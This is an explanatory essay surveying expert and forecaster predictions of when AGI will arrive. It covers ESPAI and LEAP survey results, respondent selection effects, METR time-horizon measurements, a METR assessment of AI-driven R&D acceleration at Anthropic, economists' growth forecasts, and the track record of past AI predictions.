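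Respondents asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) gave a median answer of 70 years. Those asked how likely it was within 50 years gave a median answer of 10%, and the 15th-percentile answer was 0%.

Adamczewski found that researchers' forecasts of when AI could replace a retail salesperson depended on how the question was asked. Half were asked for the year when the chance would reach 50%, and about 85% of them named 2043 or earlier. The other half were asked for the probability by 2043. Their median answer was 50%, so about half of them thought the chance would reach 50% no sooner than 2043.

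One possible reason is that asking for the year when the chance reaches 50% assumes that it will get that high. Someone who doubts this still has to give a year and may choose a moderately distant one, whereas if asked for a probability they could write 5%. Another possibility is that the fixed years influence people, since a list of 10, 20 and 40 years implies that those are sensible periods to think about.

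Question format can matter even more when the probabilities are tiny. In a 2023 survey about human extinction by 2100, the median answer was 5% when people had to give a percentage. It was one in 15 million when they had to give odds of one in some number and saw examples such as the chance of a lightning strike. Answers to timeline questions are far less sensitive to format, but if two surveys produce dates 20 years apart, the first thing to compare is the wording of their questions.

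### The 2026 LEAP forecasts

LEAP surveys a wider group of experts than ESPAI, including economists, policy researchers and people from industry as well as AI scientists. The Forecasting Research Institute asks them a new wave of questions about once a month. It asked about AGI in the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median year of 2050 if that happens. Multiplying the chance of agreement by a given year, assuming it happens before 2100, by 80% gives the overall chance of agreement by that year.

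| By | Chance if the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, their median year was 2047, which makes their overall chance about 40% by that date.

These dates are surprisingly late compared with ESPAI's. LEAP's AGI doesn't have to do physical work and can fail at a tenth of the tasks in each job, so it should arrive before HLMI. The panel also had about two and a half more years of progress to consider than the 2023 ESPAI respondents, yet its dates are no earlier. The different mix of experts could explain this, as could the requirement that most of the panel agree. The definition is also inconsistent. The institute's announcement describes a system that beats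 the 90th-percentile professional, but a footnote sets a much higher standard, which is to beat the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. It's unclear how much the footnote influenced the answers.

The panel also forecast when a model would achieve an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. The public gave the latest date here, whereas Walsh's non-experts had given much earlier dates than his specialists. For the end of 2026, the experts' median forecast was 80% success on tasks that take 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

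The panel also answered a question about AI's effect on society that didn't use the word AGI. It used a scale by the writer Nate Silver that rates technologies by their impact, with electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would be at level 8 by 2040, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10. Adding the last two gives about a one-in-three chance that AI will matter at least as much as agriculture by then. That is hard to reconcile with the view that most experts expect nothing dramatic before 2050, though AI could transform society without meeting LEAP's definition of AGI.

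Among people who answered the same question twice, nine months apart, the experts' average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between the two groups. About three-quarters of the respondents changed their rating by no more than one point.

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attribute roughly half of the variation in forecasts across all of LEAP's questions to disagreement between experts. The other half comes from each expert's own uncertainty.

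### A vote share reported as a probability

The wave 8 question asks for the chance that most of the panel will agree on something. An earlier LEAP question also relied on the panel's future opinion, and the institute at first reported the answers incorrectly.

In the panel's first wave, in the summer of 2025, respondents read three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks and outperforms any human software engineer. Respondents predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each description as the best match at the end of 2030. The average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid one, which the institute announced as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

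An expected share of the vote is different from a probability of winning. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote might think the candidate is 90% likely to win. Suppose one expert on the panel is sure that progress will be ambiguous and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid, while another sees a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that everyone will call it rapid, and otherwise expects no one to. Both could write 23%, but the first thinks there is no chance that the panel as a whole will choose "rapid". The second could also have written 0%, since that is the result they consider most likely.

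Critics pointed this out in November 2025. By early December the institute had reworded its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The new wording is accurate but much less useful for judging how likely rapid progress is.

The critics also objected that the "slow" scenario, the least ambitious of the three, left no option for people who expected even less. In that scenario, AI could handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots unloaded dishwashers in some homes. One of the report's authors replied that respondents only had to pick the closest match, so anyone expecting less would pick "slow", and added that some people thought AI had already reached that scenario. Others considered it very demanding, so experts in 2025 disagreed about what existing systems could do as well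 as about what would come next.

The wave 8 question on AGI is directly about the probability of a majority, which avoids the earlier mistake with vote shares. The two experts could now give different answers, zero and 23%. The date still depends on what future panellists will be willing to call AGI.

### Who answers

Sacher, Cotter and colleagues reported in *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026) that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. More than half of the staff and 5% of American workers thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

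Anthropic's staff see new models early and use them constantly, so they may know more. Fifty-nine percent of them said that AI cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of American adults who use AI at work. But people who expect AI to advance quickly are also more likely to join an AI company, and a survey of staff can't separate the two effects.

The same problem is more severe for *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, which covers people who attended a 2026 summit on existential security. In February 2026, 59 of them gave answers and agreed to have them published. Their median year for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, and half of their answers fell between about 2032 and 2037. In the 2023 ESPAI, the middle half of the equivalent answers ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. The two surveys used different definitions and were separated by more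 than two years of progress, but neither difference would obviously make a group agree so closely.

One commenter on the survey offered a better explanation. People who think AGI is very far away have less reason to see AI safety as urgent, so few of them become leaders in it. Those who worry about present-day harms often call themselves AI ethicists and wouldn't attend a summit on existential security.

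This kind of selection can turn a small minority into a majority. Suppose that 10% of AI researchers expect AGI by 2035, and that 20% of that group go into AI safety, compared with 1% of other researchers. Of every 1,000 researchers, 20 who expect AGI by 2035 and 9 who don't would go into safety. About 69% of safety researchers would then expect AGI by 2035, even if nobody had changed their mind after joining. These numbers are invented, and the safety leaders could still be right, but their agreement with one another is weak evidence for the date they predict.

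Researchers' views also vary with where they work. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The academics were more sceptical than the staff of leading companies that it would cause explosive growth. If that holds more widely, respondents to a survey of mostly academics, like AAAI's, will tend to give less weight to the argument behind the shortest timelines.

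*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026), led from University College London, is the largest recent survey of AI researchers. It analysed 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024 but gives no dates for AGI. 51% of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. The team didn't define AGI. The answers also don't show when respondents expect it, because someone who expects AGI in 2400 could agree that it is inevitable, and someone who thinks it will probably arrive in 2030, but that governments could prevent it, could disagree.

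O'Donovan and colleagues deliberately left out forecasts. They argue that ESPAI treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that asking for predictions hides how uncertain and varied their views are. They are right about headlines that quote a single year, but the raw ESPAI answers show that variety in more detail than a question about inevitability can, because they separate researchers who expect to wait 20 years from those who expect to wait 200. Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, accepts that the forecasts are rough, but argues that governments have to act on some guess about the future and that the guesses of well-informed people are often better than unstated ones.

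Grace in turn criticises the London survey, mainly over who answered it. The London team invited 99,516 authors of AI papers and paid them nothing. It reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey, but it analysed responses from only about 4% of those invited. ESPAI's response rate in 2023 was 15%.

Only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts invited responded, which could distort the dates. If half of the respondents expected HLMI within 20 years, but people with this view were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, only a third of those invited would hold it. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys of this kind may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve.

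AI Impacts has looked for distortions caused by who chose to respond, and found fairly small ones. The invitation was vague, which made it hard for people to decide whether to take part based on their views about AI risk, and about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Only 10% said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, so AI safety researchers can't have made up much of the sample. AI Impacts designed these checks mostly to test the survey's findings on extinction. They are less informative about dates, because someone who thinks talk of human-level AI is silly might well ignore an invitation about "the future of AI progress".

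The clearest evidence of how nonresponse affected the forecast dates comes from AI Impacts, which compared respondents with nonrespondents. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher. Those who did respond expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than other respondents, so correcting for this difference alone would make the survey's forecast slightly earlier.

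## The evidence on the points in dispute

Researchers' dates for advanced AI depend partly on claims that people can already check: that models are learning to do longer and less routine work, that AI is making AI research faster, and that employers are handing work over to AI. The evidence from 2026 supports short timelines fairly well on the first two and much less on the third.

### Are current methods enough?

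Researchers with short timelines expect models to keep completing longer tasks and to gain any missing abilities along the way. Sceptics expect models to struggle with work that requires high reliability, learning on the job or new ideas. Both sides argue over a chart that plots the "time horizons" of AI models against their release dates. The chart comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

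A METR team introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). To calculate it, METR does the following:

1. It pays skilled people to do tasks, mostly in software, and times them. A review on emptysqua.re explains that a task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. People who gave up, answered wrongly or ran out of time don't count.
2. It gives the same tasks to a model. The model has no time limit and a generous allowance of text, so it fails only by submitting a wrong answer.
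3. It fits an S-shaped curve showing the model's chance of success at each task length, on a scale where every doubling of length is an equal step. The length at which the curve passes 50% is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes, and is always much shorter.

A twelve-hour horizon means that the model has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person twelve hours, not that the model itself works for twelve hours.

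METR's time horizons for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, are about 12 hours at 50% success and 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%. These two points determine the whole curve relating success rate to task length. The last column below shows a hypothetical model with the same 50% horizon but a constant risk of a fatal mistake in every hour of work, which is what LeCun's argument about accumulating errors assumes.

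| Time a person needs | Opus 4.6, from METR's curve | Constant risk per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour 10 minutes | 80% | 93% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 79% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% | 25% |

Opus 4.6 does worse than the invented model on short tasks and better on long ones. Length is evidently only part of what makes a task hard for it, and its other weaknesses can make it fail even a one-hour task. If the curve held up to 99% success, Opus 4.6 would reach that rate only on tasks of about 19 seconds or less. That figure isn't reliable, because a few badly designed tasks could produce it. But it helps explain why a programmer who checks every answer and a manager who wants to check none can disagree about how good the same model is.

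The horizons have grown quickly. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. In May 2026, METR published an 80% horizon of just over three hours for Mythos Preview, more than two and a half times the figure for Opus 4.6.

These numbers are rough. METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 5 hours 20 minutes, with a confidence interval from under 3 hours to over 12. The test suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated how long the rest would take. Changing the suite cut the estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57%.

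The growth rate is less sensitive to errors in the human times than the individual horizons are. For *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a forum user called ErnestScribbler redid the analysis, allowing for such errors. An error as large as the usual difference between two people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. This is because an error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every horizon without changing the growth rate. METR may also have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which would change the growth rate, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this bias.

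A steady doubling in time horizons can also hide changes in how fast AI improves. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold rise.

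This makes the recent trend more impressive, though it may seem to support the sceptics. The horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, doubling every five to six months over a period that included the easier gains. Over the next year, up to Opus 4.6, it doubled in a little over three months on average, even though the gains were harder to make. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four capability measures it examined, apparently driven by models that reason at length before answering.

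### New ideas in mathematics

Results from 2026 count against the claim that language models can't produce new ideas. In May, according to The Decoder, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. By July someone using the AI model Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is very quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

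The autumn results were larger. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof, which OpenAI published with *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), also settles two other central conjectures of the field in every dimension. That month, Anthropic published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), a method for solving a basic logic problem faster than a widely used hypothesis allowed. An internal Claude model had found the core of the method without human input. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, followed in November.

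These proofs weaken the claim, made in 2024, that models only recombine what they have read, because any definition of recombination that includes them would also include most of human mathematics. A narrower objection still applies, which is that people had posed all these problems and a proof is either right or wrong. Hassabis had already distinguished solving an existing problem from thinking of a new question or theory, and these results don't test the second ability. That ability matters for timelines because researchers spend much of their effort deciding what to work on.

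### Where the models are still weak

METR tested judgment more directly in a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The team added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones to the time-horizon suite. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's coverage, models had to design new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them found none useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

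The likely reason is how companies train the models. Reinforcement learning needs a signal of success. A computer can easily check a program or a proof, but nobody can quickly check whether a research direction was a good choice.

METR's tests of individual models show the same pattern. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve, but it sometimes misread nuanced instructions. In an open-ended research task, it also chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR (2026) later judged Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

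Both sides can explain these results. A sceptic can say that judgment requires a method nobody has found, while the AI Futures Project expects research taste to improve too, but later than other skills. A score of zero can't settle this, because a model that falls just short of designing a useful evaluation gets the same score as one that is nowhere near. Knowing whether the failed designs are getting better would be more informative.

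Another weakness of METR's chart, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, is that its tasks are unrealistic. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tries to measure how much this matters by comparing horizons extrapolated from the chart with data from OpenAI and Google on what AI can do inside those companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's, so a model with an extrapolated horizon of 33 hours would reliably handle about one hour of real work at OpenAI.

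A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If horizons double every four months and real work simply lags behind the tests, the lag is around 20 months, which matters for a forecast of 2027 but not for a disagreement between 2030 and 2100. Naam's other finding, that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations from June to October 2026, is stronger evidence against short timelines because it means the gap was widening. Four months is a short period, though, and staff may have given AI harder jobs during it as they came to trust it. If the gap keeps growing for another year, forecasters will have much less reason to extrapolate METR's trend to whole jobs.

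### Is AI speeding up its own development?

The shortest timelines depend on AI doing AI research. People who doubt these timelines expect faster coding to make little difference, because companies will still be short of computing power and good ideas. Until November 2026, outsiders had to judge this mostly from what company staff said about themselves.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the first detailed outside study. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. It held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic invited METR to do the study, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic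 is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they had risen from March 2024 until then.

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
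|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers together | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would have made in 1.9 years at the old pace. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, the kind on which models were already strongest, and METR says the link to wider abilities is uncertain. Anthropic's models are also close to full marks on many of the benchmarks, which makes further gains hard to measure. Nobody can be sure that a point gained on the index in 2026 is as big an improvement as a point gained in 2024, and Fithian found the same problem with measuring progress in minutes and hours.

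METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

A forum user, dprkay (2026), reads the graph differently in *dprkay's Shortform*. In this reading, Anthropic's scores jumped once when it introduced the Mythos family, then rose at about 1.63 times the earlier slope. dprkay says the two readings fit the past about equally well, but they lead to different forecasts. If there was a single jump, a forecaster who extends the line at 1.9 times the old slope would be counting that jump again every year. dprkay accepts that METR's evidence rules out a jump with no change of slope.

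### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guessed that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The 80% applies to the pace in October 2026, not to the whole year's gains, because METR thought other factors had probably contributed to the first acceleration in late 2025. METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that such contributions could come soon.

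Readers can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and METR says Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, including intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that could speed up other developers, which is plausible, since a list of what makes research faster would be useful to a competitor. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, even for the people who saw it.

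The arrangement had other weaknesses, most of which METR disclosed. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of the METR team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. According to Bot Mutiny, METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

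Even so, the study counts for more than a company's statement about itself, partly because it went further than Anthropic had. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. A company trying to advertise its speed would probably not have published the lower figure. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed its early-warning threshold.

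### How much faster researchers would have to work

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows why AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two if it is doubling the pace of progress. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study.

Progress comes from more computing power and better software, and AI is speeding up only the software. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year. To double the total from two units to four, software has to contribute three, so it must improve three times as fast. If software used to contribute two units out of three, it has to contribute five out of six, which is 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for doubt about METR's figures.

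Better software in turn comes from researchers' labour and from experiments, which need computing power. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally, the speed of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so doubling it takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine. Faster discovery also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need more help to keep up the higher pace after some months. Cotra roughly estimates that AI must now make them about ten times as fast. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times.

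The closeness of ten and twelve is less impressive than it looks, because the square root depends on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. If labour had a weight of 0.7 instead of 0.5, improving software 2.5 times as fast would take only 3.7 times the labour, and with a weight of 0.3 it would take 21 times. Cotra says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

Self-reports are also weak evidence of how much AI speeds up work. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written in spring 2026, Benjamin Todd notes that an earlier METR study found software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain from Mythos, but Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated the real gain at about 1.6 times. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that people reported a median threefold increase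 in speed from AI, but only a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier study.

A controlled experiment would be a better way to measure how much AI helps developers, but METR (2026) found in February that its latest one no longer gave a reliable answer. More and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who did take part probably gained less from AI than those who refused, which would make it look less useful than it is. METR also couldn't accurately time developers who ran several AI agents at once.

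The estimates for 2026 are hard to reconcile. If the real gain was 1.6 times in the spring and ten times by the autumn, it grew more than sixfold in about half a year. Such rapid growth is possible but would be extraordinary, and no published method shows it. More probably, Greenblatt's figure was too low, METR's estimate of AI's contribution is too high, or researchers' labour matters more than Cotra assumed. The redacted evidence might show which of these explanations is right.

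In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind this estimate, so Claude was partly assessing its own work.

Even if the figure is right, Claude leading 26% of the work can't explain a tenfold gain. If that 26% took no human time at all, people could spend all their hours on the remaining 74% and would finish about 1.35 times as fast. The rest of the gain would have to come from help with the work that people still lead. The percentage also doesn't measure importance, and METR's finding about the most important parts of training suggests that Claude leads the easier jobs.

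The amount of code is even less informative. Anthropic reported that contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that if the new code is as good and concise as the old, researchers were more than twice as productive. Other METR staff disagree with his assumptions. Infobae, reporting on an Anthropic securities filing, said that daily code per engineer was over 45 times its 2024 level by the third quarter. Progress had only about doubled, so most of the extra code evidently did little to improve models.

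### Does capability soon become automated work?

Brooks and Narayanan expect capable machines to take decades to change the economy. Amodei suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. Economists' models differ even more widely. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) contrasts Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth with a model by Anton Korinek in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year after AGI.

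So far the American data look more like what Brooks and Narayanan expect. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that consumers and firms are adopting AI rapidly but that most firms use it lightly or not at all. They judge that AI has had small, mixed effects on jobs and a small effect on productivity. Productivity has been growing faster, but they think the causes probably predate generative AI. *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (International Business Times, 2026) reports Federal Reserve research attributing much of the improvement to investment and heavier use of equipment and labour. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.1% higher than a year before, a growth rate at the low end of the range for the previous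 two years.

The clearest signs that AI is affecting jobs concern young workers, and even these are disputed. Karger and colleagues describe a study that found a 13% relative fall in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Researchers using Danish records found a similar decline, but it wasn't strongly linked to whether a firm had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it.

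Large gains on individual tasks can be compatible with small gains for the economy. Suppose AI doubles people's speed in a tenth of all working hours. That saves 5% of the hours, so output per hour rises by about 5%, and if firms take three years to adopt the tools, the gain is under 2% a year. If AI did that tenth of the work instantly, the total gain would still be only 11%. At this stage the share of work that AI touches matters more than how good it is at that work, and the share depends on employers as well as on AI companies. (These numbers are invented.)

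The statistics also lag behind the technology. Carollo and colleagues did most of their analysis by June 2026, before the summer and autumn models came out, and a firm that buys an AI system may need a year to reorganise around it. But slow adoption can't fully explain the missing productivity gains. OpenAI and Google have strong reasons to use their own models, yet Naam found that AI managed much shorter tasks at those companies than the benchmarks suggested. Some of the gains are probably missing because the models can't yet do some work reliably.

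### What economists disagree about

Two economists who make different forecasts of growth may disagree about how good AI will become, or about what good AI would do to the economy. Karger and colleagues designed a survey to separate these two disagreements, and ran it from October 2025 to February 2026. Their final sample included 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, superforecasters, and members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average to complete.

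Respondents gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, using scenarios much like LEAP's. They then forecast economic growth and other outcomes, both overall and under each scenario. In the moderate scenario, which falls well short of AGI, AI can do almost any freelance programming job that takes an experienced person five days. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people.

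On average, the economists gave a 38.6% probability to slow AI progress, 47.4% to moderate and 14.0% to rapid, so they were not sceptical about the technology. Yet their median forecast for economic growth was 2.5% a year, close to the recent rate, and even in the rapid scenario it was only 3.5% in the late 2040s. The AI experts forecast 5.3% for the same scenario and period. Growth of 3.5% a year instead of 2.5% would make the economy about a fifth larger after twenty years. At Korinek's 18%, the economy would grow to 27 times its original size over the same period.

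Karger and colleagues found that the spread (variance) in the experts' long-run forecasts came more from different views of AI's economic effects than from different views of AI progress. This contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham, who had argued that people mostly agree about the economics and differ over whether very capable AI will arrive.

Economists' growth forecasts can be a poor guide to how much they disagree about AI. In an invented example, two economists agree that growth will be 2.5% without rapid AI progress and 3.5% with it. One gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 50%, yet their average forecasts are close, at 2.6% and 3.0%. Another two both give rapid progress a 50% chance and expect 2.5% growth without it, but one expects 3% with it and the other 8%. Their average forecasts are 2.75% and 5.25%, much further apart even though they agree on how likely rapid progress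 is.

A forecast of ordinary economic growth isn't evidence that advanced AI is far off. An economist may expect machines that outperform people by 2030 and still predict growth of 3%, because she thinks regulation, construction and an ageing workforce will slow the economy. Evidence that AI is improving faster, such as METR's study of Anthropic, may therefore change her growth forecast very little.

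The result depends on who answered and what they imagined. The organisers contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 completed the survey. In the rapid scenario, people still do some tasks better than machines, and those tasks could limit growth for a long time, as in the example of the tenth of working hours. A scenario in which machines can do every task would remove that limit. Economists who pictured it might have given very different answers and disagreed more about whether it would happen.

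## How earlier forecasts turned out

AGI hasn't arrived by most definitions, so nobody can yet say who predicted its date correctly. But many of the people who disagree about that date have also made narrower forecasts that can now be checked. From the 1950s to the 1970s, several leading researchers expected human-level machines decades too soon. Since 2022, most forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI's test scores, mathematical ability and revenue would grow. Some of the best-known people in the field have still predicted changes too early, especially AI taking over human work.

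### Sixty years of predictions

The researchers who planned the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name, thought a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written some of the first AI programs, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new theorem. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, 39 years later. A program settled the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem, in 1996, 38 years after the prediction. If that result was not important enough to count, the theorem took 68 years, until the results of 2026. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

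Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, looked for patterns in 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. They reduced each one to a single date, for example by taking the middle of a range. Fifteen of the dates had passed, and most of those came from predictions made before the AI winter of the 1980s and 1990s.

All fifteen failed predictions were too early, because until AGI exists, a prediction can only be proved wrong when its date passes. A 1965 prediction that AI would take 500 years cannot yet be counted as a failure, so a list of failed predictions makes the field look more optimistic than it was. Less famous researchers were often cautious. Nearly all of the 67 computer scientists in Michie's 1972 poll, for example, expected to wait at least 20 years. Armstrong and Sotala count a whole poll as one prediction, so those 67 responses together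 get the same weight as one enthusiast's forecast.

People have long joked that AI is always twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala found some truth in this, since about a third of the predictions they examined were for 16 to 25 years ahead. They also tested the theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. They rejected it because only 12 of 55 predictions were for dates within five years of the predictor's expected death.

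Their best-known finding was that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. It came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that the column they had read as "expert or not" actually recorded how each person had reached the prediction. Brooks and Kurzweil were each in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake, and Armstrong recalculated the figures by type of person:

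| Who made the prediction | Share 10 to 25 years ahead | Share more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The data are sparse, but people who set out to build AGI clearly expected it much sooner than AI researchers in general, perhaps because they were self-selected, as AI safety leaders are. The table doesn't show which group was right, because most of the predicted dates hadn't yet arrived.

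The error doesn't affect Armstrong and Sotala's explanation of why experts might be bad at predicting AGI. People get good at a judgment by making it often and soon finding out whether they were right, and nobody who predicts AGI gets that practice. Armstrong and Sotala also thought that people can predict "grind", progress that mainly takes work and money, much better than they can predict insight. As one example, they pointed out that mathematicians seldom try to say when someone will solve a problem like the Riemann hypothesis. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined five predictions, including the Dartmouth plan, and concluded that experts are generally overconfident and that models do better than expert judgment.

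### The 2022 tournament

Forecasters have since answered many questions with short deadlines, so their forecasts can be scored. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 superforecasters and subject specialists. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, that had answers by 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to results that AI later achieved.

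| What happened | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

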